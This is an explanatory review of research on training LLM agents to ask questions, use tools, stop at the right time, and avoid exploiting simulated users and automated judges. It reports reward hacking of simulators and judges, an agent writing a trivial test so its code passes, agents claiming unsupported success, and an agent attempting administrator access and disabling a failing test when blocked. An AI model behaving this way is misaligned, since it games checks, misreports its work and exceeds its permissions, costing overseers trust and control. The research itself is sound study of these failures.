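Before researchers began training agents on whole conversations, they had noticed that language models ask too few questions. They usually suspected preference training, in which people or a model compare two replies to the same message and the language model learns to produce the preferred kind. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) studied "grounding acts", the moves speakers make to check that they understand each other, such as asking a question to resolve an ambiguity. According to *STaR-GATE* (2024), that study found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, correlated negatively with asking follow-up questions.

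A likely reason agents ask too little is that a question looks unhelpful to a rater who can't see the next exchange. Suppose half of the travellers who ask for a flight to Rome want to leave from Heathrow and half from Gatwick. A rater compares "I've found you a flight from Heathrow" with "Which airport would you like to leave from?" The first reply looks more helpful because it already contains a flight. But asking would lead to the right flight for every traveller, while guessing would do so for only half of them.

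*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) tested this idea by training models on preferences that account for the following turn. On question-answering tasks, these models did better than models trained on ratings of single replies, and they could learn when to ask as well as how. This supports the view that judging replies one at a time was part of the problem.

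A lack of credit for useful questions can't be the whole explanation. In the shopping game, GRPO scores the entire conversation, so a useful question gets credit for the right answer that follows, but the agent still stopped asking later questions.

### Tools that the agent stops using

The same pattern appears with tools, where an agent learns by imitation to make calls and then stops making them. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images with two tools, one that enlarges part of the image and one that runs Python code. They made three sets of 2,000 examples, differing in the number of calls per tool-using example. Each set also has the same 500 examples without tools. They then gave the three resulting models the same GRPO training, with a reward only for the correct final answer.

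| Calls per tool-using example | Answers that used a tool, before and after GRPO | Accuracy with tools available, before and after | Accuracy with tools disabled, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% → 75.0% | 59.3% → 67.7% | 59.7% → 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% → 20.8% | 47.4% → 67.7% | 62.1% → 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | 43.5% → 66.2% | 63.5% → 68.9% |

The model that had seen the most tool calls almost stopped making them. All three models had nearly the same accuracy after training, so accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

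Hu and colleagues derive a simple equation for this. For a given question, let I be the probability that the model uses a tool, C its accuracy when it does, and D its accuracy when it doesn't. Under idealised training that rewards only correct answers,

rate of change of I = I(1 − I)(C − D)

Tool use grows if the model does better with tools than without them, and shrinks if it does worse. The model in the last row of the table was initially 20 points less accurate with tools available than with them disabled, so the equation predicts that it will stop using them.

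The factor I(1 − I) makes this hard to reverse. It is 0.25 when the model uses a tool half the time, but less than 0.05 when it does so 5% of the time. If a tool became useful after its use had collapsed to 5%, its use would at first grow about a fifth as fast as it would from 50%. The same equation applies to questions for a user if C and D stand for the average reward with and without asking, including any penalty, so asking would also recover slowly if training had nearly eliminated it, even when the reward favoured it.

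Not all of the decline was under-use, because the model was using the tools badly and its score improved when it stopped. But it missed the chance to use them well. Hu and colleagues showed this by going back to the examples with four or more calls and keeping 320, choosing the tool-using ones with the most reasoning before each call. They repeated these to keep the total amount of training text about the same. After the same GRPO training, accuracy was 69.8% with tools and 68.6% without, so the tools now helped. A random selection with a similar mix of examples reached 68.4% with tools, which suggests that the reasoning before each call accounts for only part of the improvement.

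The better model sometimes used tools less. On a set of questions about charts, it used one in 0.6% of its answers, compared with 2.2% for the model trained on all 2,000 examples, but it was more accurate. A low rate of tool use is therefore weak evidence of under-use unless we know whether more calls would have helped.

### Tools that the agent hardly ever tries

An agent can also neglect a tool from the start. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model that operates a desktop computer. It can look at screenshots and click, or call text tools that act directly, for example by editing a spreadsheet. Tools applied to 230 of the 309 test tasks, and the model called one in 23.9% of these. In the video player VLC, tools applied to 16 of 17 tasks, and the model never called any.

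Making the tools available raised the model's success rate from 30.5% to 34.5%, but the tool calls can't explain the whole gain. In VLC, success rose from 24.7% to 40.0% even though the model never called a tool. Fan and colleagues attribute that rise to changes in the prompt and variation between runs.

Reinforcement learning on task success alone didn't improve performance on tasks outside the training set. According to Fan and colleagues, one reason is that the model never produced successful calls to the harder tools, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. After they added a bonus for tool calls that ran successfully, the share of spreadsheet tasks in which the model used a tool rose from 3% to 33% within 23 training steps.

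Accuracy on new tasks did not change. At least 98% of the calls ran without an error, but many did nothing useful. None of the 23 calls that used a search pattern to find and replace text did what the task required, nor did any of the 16 file conversions. The software still reported success, even when a search matched nothing.

The 23.9% figure therefore also overstates under-use, since it may be reasonable for the model to avoid a tool it can't operate properly. The model lacked both the skill to use some tools and the habit of trying them, and the bonus supplied only the habit.

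### Do deployed coding agents stop too early?

Fu describes coding agents that pass a few easy tests of their own and declare the job done. Agents that do office work show the same habit, Fu reports: they guess roughly what the user expects and submit something barely adequate after very few steps. Fu has found that forcing the agent to continue, or training it on better examples, helps a lot, and that the habit tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable. Fu bases these observations on practical experience and gives no counts.

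Fu also quotes the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. The card for Claude Haiku 4.5 describes "agentic laziness", in which models "stop working on a problem prematurely, give incomplete answers, or cut corners on tasks". The card for Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, reports that the model increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment for reward. Neither quotation gives a rate of early stopping.

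One of Fu's own examples casts doubt on the claim that such agents exploit no loophole and so aren't reward hacking. In a DeepMind experiment, an agent has to write both a test and the code that passes it. It tests only that an empty list produces an empty list, then writes code that always returns an empty list. If passing that test earns the reward, the agent's freedom to write a weak test is a loophole.

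The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues nearly the opposite, that training teaches agents never to stop. An agent that runs out of legitimate ideas during training could report that it is stuck, but if the environment contains no user, nobody receives the report and it earns no reward. Only further attempts, including attempts to cheat, can earn a reward, so training reinforces persistence.

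Adding a few impossible tasks may not solve this. If the agent can tell within a few steps that each one is impossible, it may learn to report problems early in a task but never after a long effort. Companies also build training environments with different ideas of what a user wants, so the agent may find no consistent rule about when to return to the user and may keep working by default. The author calls this speculative and has no direct evidence about the quality of the simulated users.

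The two accounts could both be true of the same model, because Fu describes an agent that expects its work to pass, while the essay describes one that has found no way to finish.

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, provide evidence on tasks that the agent can finish. They gave five models real software bugs to fix, saved the code after every step, and later ran the official tests on each version. The agents never saw these tests. In successful runs, the agents usually kept working long after they had fixed the bug:

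| Model | Median share of steps after the first correct fix |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Python tasks | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, nine other languages | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Python tasks | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, nine other languages | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Python tasks | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Python tasks | 36% |

The agents used about half to two-thirds of the extra steps for checking, such as running tests or writing new ones, so they weren't quitting as soon as an easy test passed. Continuing also carried some risk, because in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one.

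Some of the extra work is useful, because an agent that can't see the official tests has good reason to check its fix. Successful runs also aren't useful for studying early submission. Qwen3-Coder solved only 44% of the Python tasks, and in nearly all of its failures it never had a correct fix. Some of those runs may have ended too early, but Cim and colleagues don't classify them by cause. A bug fix also has a clearer endpoint than the long, loosely specified jobs that Fu describes.

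Results from *Done, But Still Working* (2026) also suggest that coding agents tend to stop late. Fine-tuning an agent to stop at better moments cut its costs by 27.6% over 178 tasks and raised the share of tasks it solved by 2.5 percentage points. If the agent had mostly been stopping too early, better timing should have made it work longer and cost more. Early submission can still be very damaging. In the same experiments, the share of tasks solved was 63.5 percentage points lower for an agent fine-tuned to stop at random moments than for the one fine-tuned to stop at better moments.

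For tasks the agent can't finish alone, the evidence favours the essay, though not its strongest claim. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with bugs that agents could fix, then introduced faults into the working environment. Some of these faults need a person's help. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to edit a folder it had no permission to change. After five steps, it had enough evidence to conclude that only someone with higher privileges could restore access. It kept trying to write to the folder, attempted to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

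This is a very clear case of under-asking, because the agent can't succeed without help and could easily ask for it. Across eight models, the agent had gathered enough evidence to know it needed outside help in 98.6% of the runs that required it, yet 33.5% continued until they had used all 80 steps. About two-thirds ended sooner, but that doesn't always mean the agent honestly reported failure, since Chen and colleagues also found agents claiming success that the record didn't support.

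They then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and told them that this was an acceptable way to finish. The share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Evidently, most of the models could report being stuck once they had an explicit way to do so. Qwen3-Coder-30B hardly changed, because it rarely used the tool. In a few runs, agents also handed over problems that would have gone away on a retry.

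These faults became clear after seven or eight steps on average, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction that agents are worst at giving up after a very long effort. It also doesn't show that training without a user caused the persistence, because Chen and colleagues tested finished models. Showing this would require training the same model twice, once with a simulated user who rewards a justified report of failure and once without one.

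## How do agents learn to exploit simulated users and automated judges?

An agent in training can earn more reward by doing its task better, or by learning what makes the simulated user or the judge respond favourably. Reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish between the two, since both produce high-scoring trajectories. The difference appears only when the agent is tested with a different user or judge.

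### Why a simulated user is part of the reward

The task reward depends on the whole conversation, and the simulator writes the user's half. Suppose its instructions describe a traveller who is leaving from Gatwick, needs a refundable ticket and will pay at most £200. If the simulator recites all of this in reply to "How can I help?", the agent can book the right flight without learning to ask questions. A simulator that is too cooperative may accept a non-refundable ticket, and one that loses track of its instructions may ask for the wrong airport.

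How much the agent gains from these faults depends on how it is scored. If the reward depends on whether the user seems satisfied, the agent gets the same reward for a wrong ticket that the user accepts as for the right one. It gets no reward for the wrong ticket when a program compares the booking with the instructions, but a leak still helps it.

The agent can exploit a fault only if its own behaviour affects how often the fault occurs. If the simulator accepted the wrong ticket 10% of the time whatever the agent said, its mistakes would add noise to the rewards without favouring any behaviour. But suppose it accepts the wrong ticket 10% of the time when the agent describes the ticket plainly, and 60% of the time when the agent adds that refundable tickets are poor value. If acceptance earns the reward, GRPO will reinforce adding that claim.

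Simulators often depart from their instructions. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures found in about 50 conversations, in which models of 7 and 8 billion parameters played customers, into five types. The last column of this table is an inference about what an agent might learn from each type.

| Failure | Share of failures | What an agent might learn |
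|---|---|---|
| Confuses parts of the goal, such as which item to return and which to exchange | 33% | Ask less, so that the user has fewer chances to get confused |
| Contradicts its instructions, for example by inventing card details it doesn't have | 23% | Press for details until the user makes them up |
| Ends the conversation too early or never ends it | 21% | Use phrases that make the user leave, if leaving counts as success |
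| Runs out of turns before making all its requests | 12% | Skip questions to save turns |
| Fixates on one part of the goal | 11% | Finish the easy part and let the user forget the rest |

Two of these lessons lead the agent to ask too few questions, so an unreliable simulator could discourage questions even if the reward doesn't penalize them. Larger simulators are also unreliable. Mehri and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and found failure rates of 10% to 40%.

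*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models prompted to act as users also tend to accept wrong work and give away the correct answer too soon. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent tutors a simulated student whose instructions contain the full solution to a maths problem. The agent is rewarded for a correct final answer, so it can succeed by getting the student to reveal the solution.

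### The same training with two simulated users

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how the predictability of the simulated user affects what an agent learns. The agents handle requests such as business travel bookings by reading and changing records in a database. The reward comes from comparing the final database with the correct one, so an agent can't earn it by fooling a judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the user.

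A language model's temperature controls how randomly it chooses words. At 0.1, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so it answers similar messages in similar ways. At 1.0, its replies vary more. Zeng and colleagues trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter agent, one with the simulated user's temperature at 0.1 and one with it at 1.0. They tested both on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the simulated user.

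| | Trained with the user at 0.1 (predictable) | Trained with the user at 1.0 (varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Higher, and rises faster | Lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user | Stays high | Stable |
| Test with GPT-4.1 as the user | Rises, then falls | Stable or improving, and higher by the end |

The agent trained with the predictable simulated user looked better during training, and testing it with the same user model did not reveal a problem. When GPT-4.1 simulated the user, the agent's score on the retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply.

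Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking". They suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. This could raise the reward despite the database check, because a user who volunteers a preference makes the correct final state easier to reach.

However, they infer the hacking from the curves and don't identify the phrasings. The agent could produce the same curves without any trick if it had never learned to deal with users who express themselves differently. Counting how often each user volunteers information would help separate these explanations. The higher training reward is also ambiguous, since a predictable user may make the tasks easier.

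The final score here doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, because the test also checks the database. But GPT-4.1 simulates the customer, so the experiment shows only that the agent's skill didn't carry over from one model to another.

The same problem could affect the main result in *LOGIGEN*. The finished 32-billion-parameter agent solved 79.5% of τ²-Bench, compared with 40.7% for the model it started from. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and this test, and the smaller experiment showed that testing with the same simulated user can miss a decline. However, Zeng and colleagues trained the finished agent with the varied user, and in the smaller experiment this kind of training held up better when GPT-4.1 played the user. They regard a higher temperature as only a first step, and propose using several models as users, giving them different personalities and having them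 interrupt.

### When the judge gives points away

In the story-twist game Turtle-Gym, one language model both answers the agent's questions and scores its explanations. Yao and colleagues found that when agents confused the training judge with long answers, the judge sometimes revealed hidden details of the twist, which an agent could use in its next submission. At other times, the judge gave points to an explanation that didn't meet the rubric.

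In the test, with GPT-4o in both roles, the UserRL agent kept a much smaller share of its training reward than the agent trained with behaviour regularisers. Dividing the published test scores by these shares gives rough training scores:

| Agent, 4 billion parameters | Training score (implied) | Test score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 0.39 | 0.059 | 0.154 |
| With behaviour regularisers | 0.20 | 0.113 | 0.575 |

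The UserRL agent scored about twice as high as the regularised one in training and about half as high in the test. A developer who chose between them by training reward would pick the worse agent. (Yao and colleagues describe both shares as high, but 0.154 means that 85% of the reward disappeared.)

A stricter test judge could explain part of both drops, but it is less likely to explain why the ranking reversed. The regularised agent still scored no better than the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o is also a language model, so even the test scores may include points that a person would not give.

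Training with an automated judge can also lead a model to ask questions that nobody will answer. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line of everyday conversations written by people. The judge, which started out as the same model, compared each prediction with the real line. It awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information.

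The judge's scores rose throughout training to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 when the model reasoned before replying. Much of the increase came from tricks, such as writing at implausible length, reaffirming details for no reason and repeating recent lines word for word. The model also offered several alternative replies in parentheses and asked superfluous clarifying questions.

The model got no information from these questions, because each training example ended with its reply. The completeness score may explain why asking them was rewarded. It measures how much of the real line's content appears in the prediction, so extra material can't reduce it, just as extra tool calls couldn't reduce the recall reward of Tian and colleagues. Adding a question may raise the score if the real speaker might have asked one. The score for similar meaning should have discouraged such padding, but the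 small judge evidently didn't penalize it enough.

Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler tricks with filters and then added a reward based on length. They report that other hacks followed but don't say which. This is unsurprising, because controlling length removes only one way to impress the judge.

They checked the trained models in two ways that don't involve a judge model. They measured the log probability each model assigned to the real lines, where closer to zero is better. Two people also compared 100 predictions from each model with the real lines and chose the more appropriate reply.

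| Training | Mean log probability of the real line | Win rate against the real line |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score, without reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitating the real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning, rewarded for making the real line more probable | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The models trained with the judge never won a comparison, while the untrained model won more than a third. Reasoning improved the model when the reward was tied to what people had said, but it led the model to exploit the judge more when the reward came from the judge.

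The judge had passed a reasonable check before training. On 100 samples, its scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model whose own scores correlated above 0.5 with human ratings. The model still learned to exploit it, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of whether a model will exploit it. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but Gandhi and colleagues found it too expensive to use in training, and a model trained against it might have found different tricks.

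### What better simulators achieve

The best evidence that the choice of simulator affects real users comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter assistant several times, changing only the simulated user. In one version, a 14-billion-parameter model role-played the user from a prompt, which is the usual method. In another, they first fine-tuned that model on user messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two language models scored each training conversation.

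They then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, with two assistants side by side. On each of at least five turns, the participant chose the better reply.

| Test | Original assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' score out of 100, role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Judges' score out of 100, fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
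| Win rate against the original, judged by language models on WildBench | – | 55.4% | 68.4% |
| Win rate against the original, judged by people | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The first row shows no real difference between the two trained assistants, so a developer who tested only with the role-playing user would not know which to prefer. The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points when tested with that user but only 12 with the fine-tuned user. People showed no detectable preference for it over the original, with a 95% confidence interval for its win rate of 46.5% to 54.9%. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to both the original and the other trained assistant, which it beat 57.3% of the time.

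On WildBench, a set of tasks drawn from real chatbot conversations, language models judged the improvement to be larger than people did in a separate test (68.4% against 58.1%). The two tests used different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the judges.

Training with the role-playing user produced gains that didn't carry over to people. It didn't make the assistant worse with them, whereas training with the predictable user in *LOGIGEN* eventually made the agent worse with GPT-4.1. Suh and colleagues say the gains didn't carry over because role-playing models are too cooperative and well organised, so the assistant meets only a narrow range of behaviour. The training judges may also have contributed. Participants often found the writing of the assistant trained with the role-playing user stiff and full of bullet points, and some found the other assistant's writing too long.

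More elaborate role-playing helped somewhat. Starting each conversation with a real person's message raised the win rate over the original assistant on WildBench from 55.4% to 59.9%, and adding personalities such as an impatient user raised it to 61.3%. Using a larger model to play these personalities brought no statistically significant improvement. A larger fine-tuned simulator did help, with a win rate of 75.0% at 32 billion parameters. Language models judged all these comparisons, because people tested only the simplest role-playing version.

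The study also provides little evidence about tool-using agents, because its assistants had no tools. On WildBench, using the fine-tuned simulated user instead of the simplest role-playing one made no significant difference on maths and coding tasks. The simulator may still matter when answers can be checked, since the *LOGIGEN* agent got worse on tasks of that kind. That agent had to get the details of each request from the user, whereas many maths and coding questions contain everything the assistant needs.

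Wang and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect small errors in a simulator to matter more in long conversations. Let J be the agent's expected total reward with a real or a simulated user. They prove that

|J(real) − J(simulated)| ≤ R × [Hδ₀ + (H − 1)δ₁ + … + δ₍H₋₁₎]

H is the number of turns and R is the largest reward possible on one turn. Each δ measures how much the probabilities of the simulator's replies differ from a real user's on that turn. It ranges from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they never overlap. An early difference has a larger weight because it can affect every later turn. If δ is the same on every turn, the bracket equals 15δ for a five-turn conversation and 55δ for a ten-turn one, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit.

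This growth comes from adding up rewards over all the turns. In the experiments, only the final result earns a reward, so the same argument gives a limit of R times the sum of the δs, which is 5δR for five turns and 10δR for ten. Both formulas are upper limits, and the actual gap may be far smaller.

To reduce these differences, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter simulator on recorded conversations, a step they call calibration. They then used it to train a 4-billion-parameter agent to tutor maths and edit documents. They scored the edited documents with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference text.

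| Training | Maths accuracy | Editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed, recorded conversations | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| With a prompted simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| With the calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

In maths, calibration added only 2.2 percentage points, or about four of the 200 test problems, and the results with the prompted simulator varied by more than that between runs. The editing results are more informative. Training with the prompted simulator made the agent worse than it was without training, and its output grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. That could happen if the agent had learned to rely on a user who approves of anything or supplies the missing text, but Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

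They describe the calibrated simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but it learned from conversations in which no people took part. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, played the user in those conversations and in the final tests, and it also decided whether the maths answers were correct. The experiment shows that an agent does better with a particular user after training with an imitation of that user, but it doesn't show whether calibration helps the agent serve people better.

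Mehri and colleagues try to stop simulators from losing track of their goals. They have a language model split the user's goal into parts, such as booking a flight and getting an aisle seat, and update the status of each part after every turn. When they showed the simulator these parts and their statuses before each reply, its average success rate in keeping to the goal rose by up to 5.4 percentage points. Fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning increased the improvement to as much as 14.1 points.

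The same kind of list supplied both the reward for this reinforcement learning and the final scores, so a simulator could in principle learn to exploit the model that fills it in. Human annotators largely agreed with the automated assessments, so this is less of a worry. But a simulator that follows its instructions perfectly may still be unlike a person. Some customers who ask for their money back settle for store credit, and an agent trained only with simulated customers who never give way may be badly prepared for them. Developers would need records of what real customers do to find out how often a simulated customer should give way.

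## What are behaviour regularisers, and how well do they work?

A behaviour regulariser is a reward term or constraint meant to discourage a specific interaction habit, such as submitting one answer after another. In the experiments that compare training with and without a regulariser, the targeted habit nearly always became rarer. The effect on task success is less consistent, and some of the reported improvement comes from other changes to the training.

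### Two terms that sound similar

Reinforcement learning of language models often includes a KL penalty, which discourages the agent from drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. If π is the probability that the agent gives to an action and π₀ is the probability that the reference model gives to it, the penalty is

β × average of ln(π/π₀)

The average is over the actions the agent takes, and β sets the penalty's strength. Suppose that in half of all conversations, the reference model asks travellers to confirm an airport they have already named. An agent that keeps this habit incurs no KL penalty for it, but one that cuts the rate to 1% incurs a penalty of 0.64β, or about 0.006 with β = 0.01. A KL penalty therefore discourages changes to the reference model's habits, good or bad, while a behaviour regulariser would penalise the needless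 confirmation itself. *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) combines a KL penalty (β = 0.01) with a separate penalty for excess calls when training agents to call tools.

"Behaviour-regularised" also has an older meaning in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and can't try anything new. The regulariser keeps the new policy close to the behaviour policy, meaning whatever produced the recordings, because the recordings provide no evidence about actions they don't contain. Like the KL penalty, it restrains change in general rather than targeting any particular habit.

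### Forms of regulariser

Most behaviour regularisers subtract something from the reward:

| What the penalty targets | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|
| Every action that involves the user | w × U, where U is the number of such actions |
| Consecutive user actions | λ for each user action that directly follows another |
| Tool calls beyond a budget | α × max(0, n − B)/B, for n calls and a budget of B |
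| Effort demanded of the user | A larger amount for questions that are harder to answer |
| Repeated observations | γ for each result the agent has already seen in the same episode |

A flat penalty per submission and a penalty for consecutive submissions can treat the same number of submissions very differently. Suppose one agent probes a hidden function three times and then submits three answers in a row, while another submits an answer after each of its three probes. A flat penalty of 0.05 per submission subtracts 0.15 from both rewards. A penalty of λ for each submission that immediately follows another subtracts 2λ from the first agent's reward and nothing from the second's.

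Abdelaziz and colleagues use the budget form. Their main reward includes the share of required steps that the agent completes, which encourages extra calls, as the recall reward in *ASTRA* did. They set the budget at 1.5 times the number of calls in a reference solution, rounded up. A task that needs four calls has a budget of six, so the agent can make two exploratory calls without a penalty. With their settings, each call beyond the sixth on this task subtracts 0.0125 from the reward, while completing one of the four steps adds 0.125. If we ignore the smaller reward terms, a call over the budget raises the expected reward when it has more than a 10% chance of completing a missing step.

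A 4-billion-parameter model retrained without this penalty scored 25.0 on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, compared with 29.0 for the model trained with the full reward. On T-Eval, which tests several tool-use skills, it scored 76.5 instead of 78.2. Scores on the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench hardly differed. The slack in the budget seems to matter, because the same penalty without slack did worse than no penalty on two of the three tests.

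A designer can also limit a behaviour instead of penalising it by a fixed amount. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trains an agent that writes Python code and can ask about unclear requests. The agent maximises its expected reward, subject to a cap on the average number of questions per episode. The designer can choose this number directly, without working out which penalty would produce it. Because the cap applies to the average, the agent can ask nothing about clear requests and several questions about a confusing one. The cap counts individual questions, so the agent gains nothing by packing several into one message. The usual way to enforce such a cap is to penalise each question by an amount that rises while the average is over the limit and falls while it is under. At any moment in training, this method amounts to a flat penalty per question.

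Regularisers can also discourage agents from asking too few questions. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a judge compares each intermediate turn with a list of the points a request leaves unclear. An agent that answers too early gets −2.0 for that turn. A question about nothing on the list gets −0.8, a question about at least one item gets 0.8, and a question that covers every item gets 1.0.

Some designs differ mainly in when the regulariser applies. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards efficient interaction only if the final answer is correct, so an agent can't earn that reward by failing quickly. *IntentRL* (2026) trains an agent to clarify a research request before the research begins, and penalises repeated questions. It compares sentence embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), so it can detect a repeated question even if it is reworded.

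With ordinary GRPO, a penalty for one bad question also reduces the credit for the good questions around it. Li and colleagues avoid this by calculating the advantages for per-turn rewards separately, so that each reward applies only to its own turn.

### Why tuning a flat penalty failed

Yao and colleagues developed the most fully tested set of regularisers for over-checking, after a flat penalty had disappointed them. They first trained agents to maximise

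R − wU

where R is the task reward and U is the number of submissions that the user has to check. They tried three values of w. Penalising submissions could reduce the burden on the user, but it could also reduce task success, because the agents explored less. None of the weights gave a better trade-off between the two. Yao and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, which contain too little information to teach an agent how to gather evidence and use it.

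Another possible reason is that the penalty discourages agents from submitting at all. An agent can succeed in these games only by submitting an answer, and every submission, including the first, incurs the same penalty, w. If the agent's best answer is right with probability p, submitting it on the last turn raises the expected reward only if p is greater than w. Without training, Qwen3-8B solves about 5% of the Function-Gym tasks, so with a penalty of 0.1 it would often do better to submit nothing. It would then seldom learn that better probes lead to answers worth submitting. This is an inference from the formula, and Yao and colleagues don't report whether their agents stopped submitting.

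They went on to set w to zero and changed the training in two other ways. They call the combination Behavioral Agentic Optimization (BAO).

The first change was to the example games that the agent imitates before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o produced these examples, as it did for the UserRL method of Qian and colleagues, but Yao and colleagues prompted it to show planning and revision. Planning means keeping track of the remaining turns, gathering information early, and choosing the questions that reduce uncertainty most. Revision means keeping a list of hypotheses and, when a result contradicts them, correcting them instead of guessing again. Yao and colleagues used 92 examples for Function-Gym, 80 for Telepathy-Gym and 199 for Turtle-Gym, and gave the UserRL agents the same number of ordinary examples.

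The second change added a pair of penalties. One deducts 0.002 for each submission that directly follows another. It still penalises the agent for involving the user, but not when the agent has just asked a question or run a probe.

The other penalty is for failed runs that end early, which can happen when an agent thinks at such length that it exhausts its token budget. If the run lasts T′ turns out of a possible T, the reward for each turn falls by

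0.01 × (T − T′)/T′

Over all T′ turns, the penalty totals 0.01(T − T′). A failed run that ends after 5 of 15 turns loses 0.02 on each turn, or 0.10 in total. One that ends after 10 turns loses 0.05 in total. An agent that can't finish its first turn within the token budget loses a further 0.5.

Yao and colleagues didn't test a flat penalty together with the new examples. The penalty might have worked better with an agent that had already learned to explore, so their results don't rule out flat penalties in general.

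### How a penalty of 0.002 can change behaviour

The penalty for consecutive submissions looks negligible. An agent that ends a game with ten submissions in a row loses 0.018, while solving the task earns 1. If the agent maximised its expected reward, it would accept this loss for a two-percentage-point increase in its chance of success.

But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify a small penalty, as happened with the penalty for a redundant question when every rollout succeeded. Suppose four rollouts of the same task use all their turns and incur penalties of 0, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006. The table shows their advantages if all four fail and if only the first two succeed.

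| Penalty | Reward, all fail | Advantage | Reward, first two succeed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.34 | 1 | +1.002 |
| 0.002 | −0.002 | +0.45 | 0.998 | +0.998 |
| 0.004 | −0.004 | −0.45 | −0.004 | −0.998 |
| 0.006 | −0.006 | −1.34 | −0.006 | −1.002 |

When all four attempts in a group fail, the penalties alone determine the advantages, and one extra penalised submission lowers the advantage by 0.89. The same extra submission lowers it by only 0.004 when two of the attempts succeed.

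Yao and colleagues neither propose nor test this explanation, which is also an inference from the formula. Their version of GRPO calculates each turn's advantage from the discounted rewards that follow it, but divides by the same standard deviation, so it magnifies small penalties in the same way. Suppose the rollout with a total penalty of 0.006 in the failed group above ended with four submissions in a row. The first penalised submission would get an advantage of −0.84, while a probe ten turns earlier would get +1.11. The credit is therefore roughly where it should be, although the last submission would get +0.45 because only one penalty remains to be counted at that point.

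The magnification depends on how often all the rollouts in a group get the same task reward. Yao and colleagues sample eight rollouts per task. If an agent solves a task 10% of the time, 43% of its groups will be all failures. If it solves the task half the time, fewer than 1% of its groups will be all failures or all successes. The penalty should therefore have the most influence on tasks that the agent almost always fails or almost always solves.

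The explanation fits the results when Yao and colleagues varied the penalty by a factor of ten. These are for the 4-billion-parameter agent in Function-Gym:

| Penalty per consecutive submission | Tasks solved | User-involvement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 73.1% | 24.2% |
| 0.002 | 69.2% | 21.5% |
| 0.005 | 66.7% | 20.6% |

The size of the penalty makes no difference in groups that differ only in how often it applies, so increasing it should have a weak effect. The submission rate fell by less than four percentage points. The share of tasks solved also fell as the penalty increased, but the difference was only five tasks out of 78. A similar tenfold change in the penalty for runs that end early also made little difference.

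The results from Turtle-Gym fit this explanation less well. The judge there gives partial scores, so exact ties between rollouts should be less common, yet the penalties reduced submissions more than in the other games. Repeating the training with a minimum standard deviation would test the explanation directly. With the minimum of 0.05 that Raj and colleagues used, the advantages of +1.34 and −1.34 would shrink to +0.06 and −0.06. Finding that the penalty then had little effect would support the explanation.

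### Training with and without the penalties

The ablations by Yao and colleagues, in which they remove one part of the method at a time, help to separate the effect of the penalties from that of the new examples. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter agents, where "rate" is the user-involvement rate:

| Training | Function-Gym: solved | Rate | Telepathy-Gym: solved | Rate | Turtle-Gym: score | Rate |
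|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (UserRL) | 52.6% | 37.6% | 65.9% | 42.5% | 0.059 | 76.2% |
| Penalties only | 47.4% | 24.8% | 56.1% | 14.5% | 0.115 | 33.6% |
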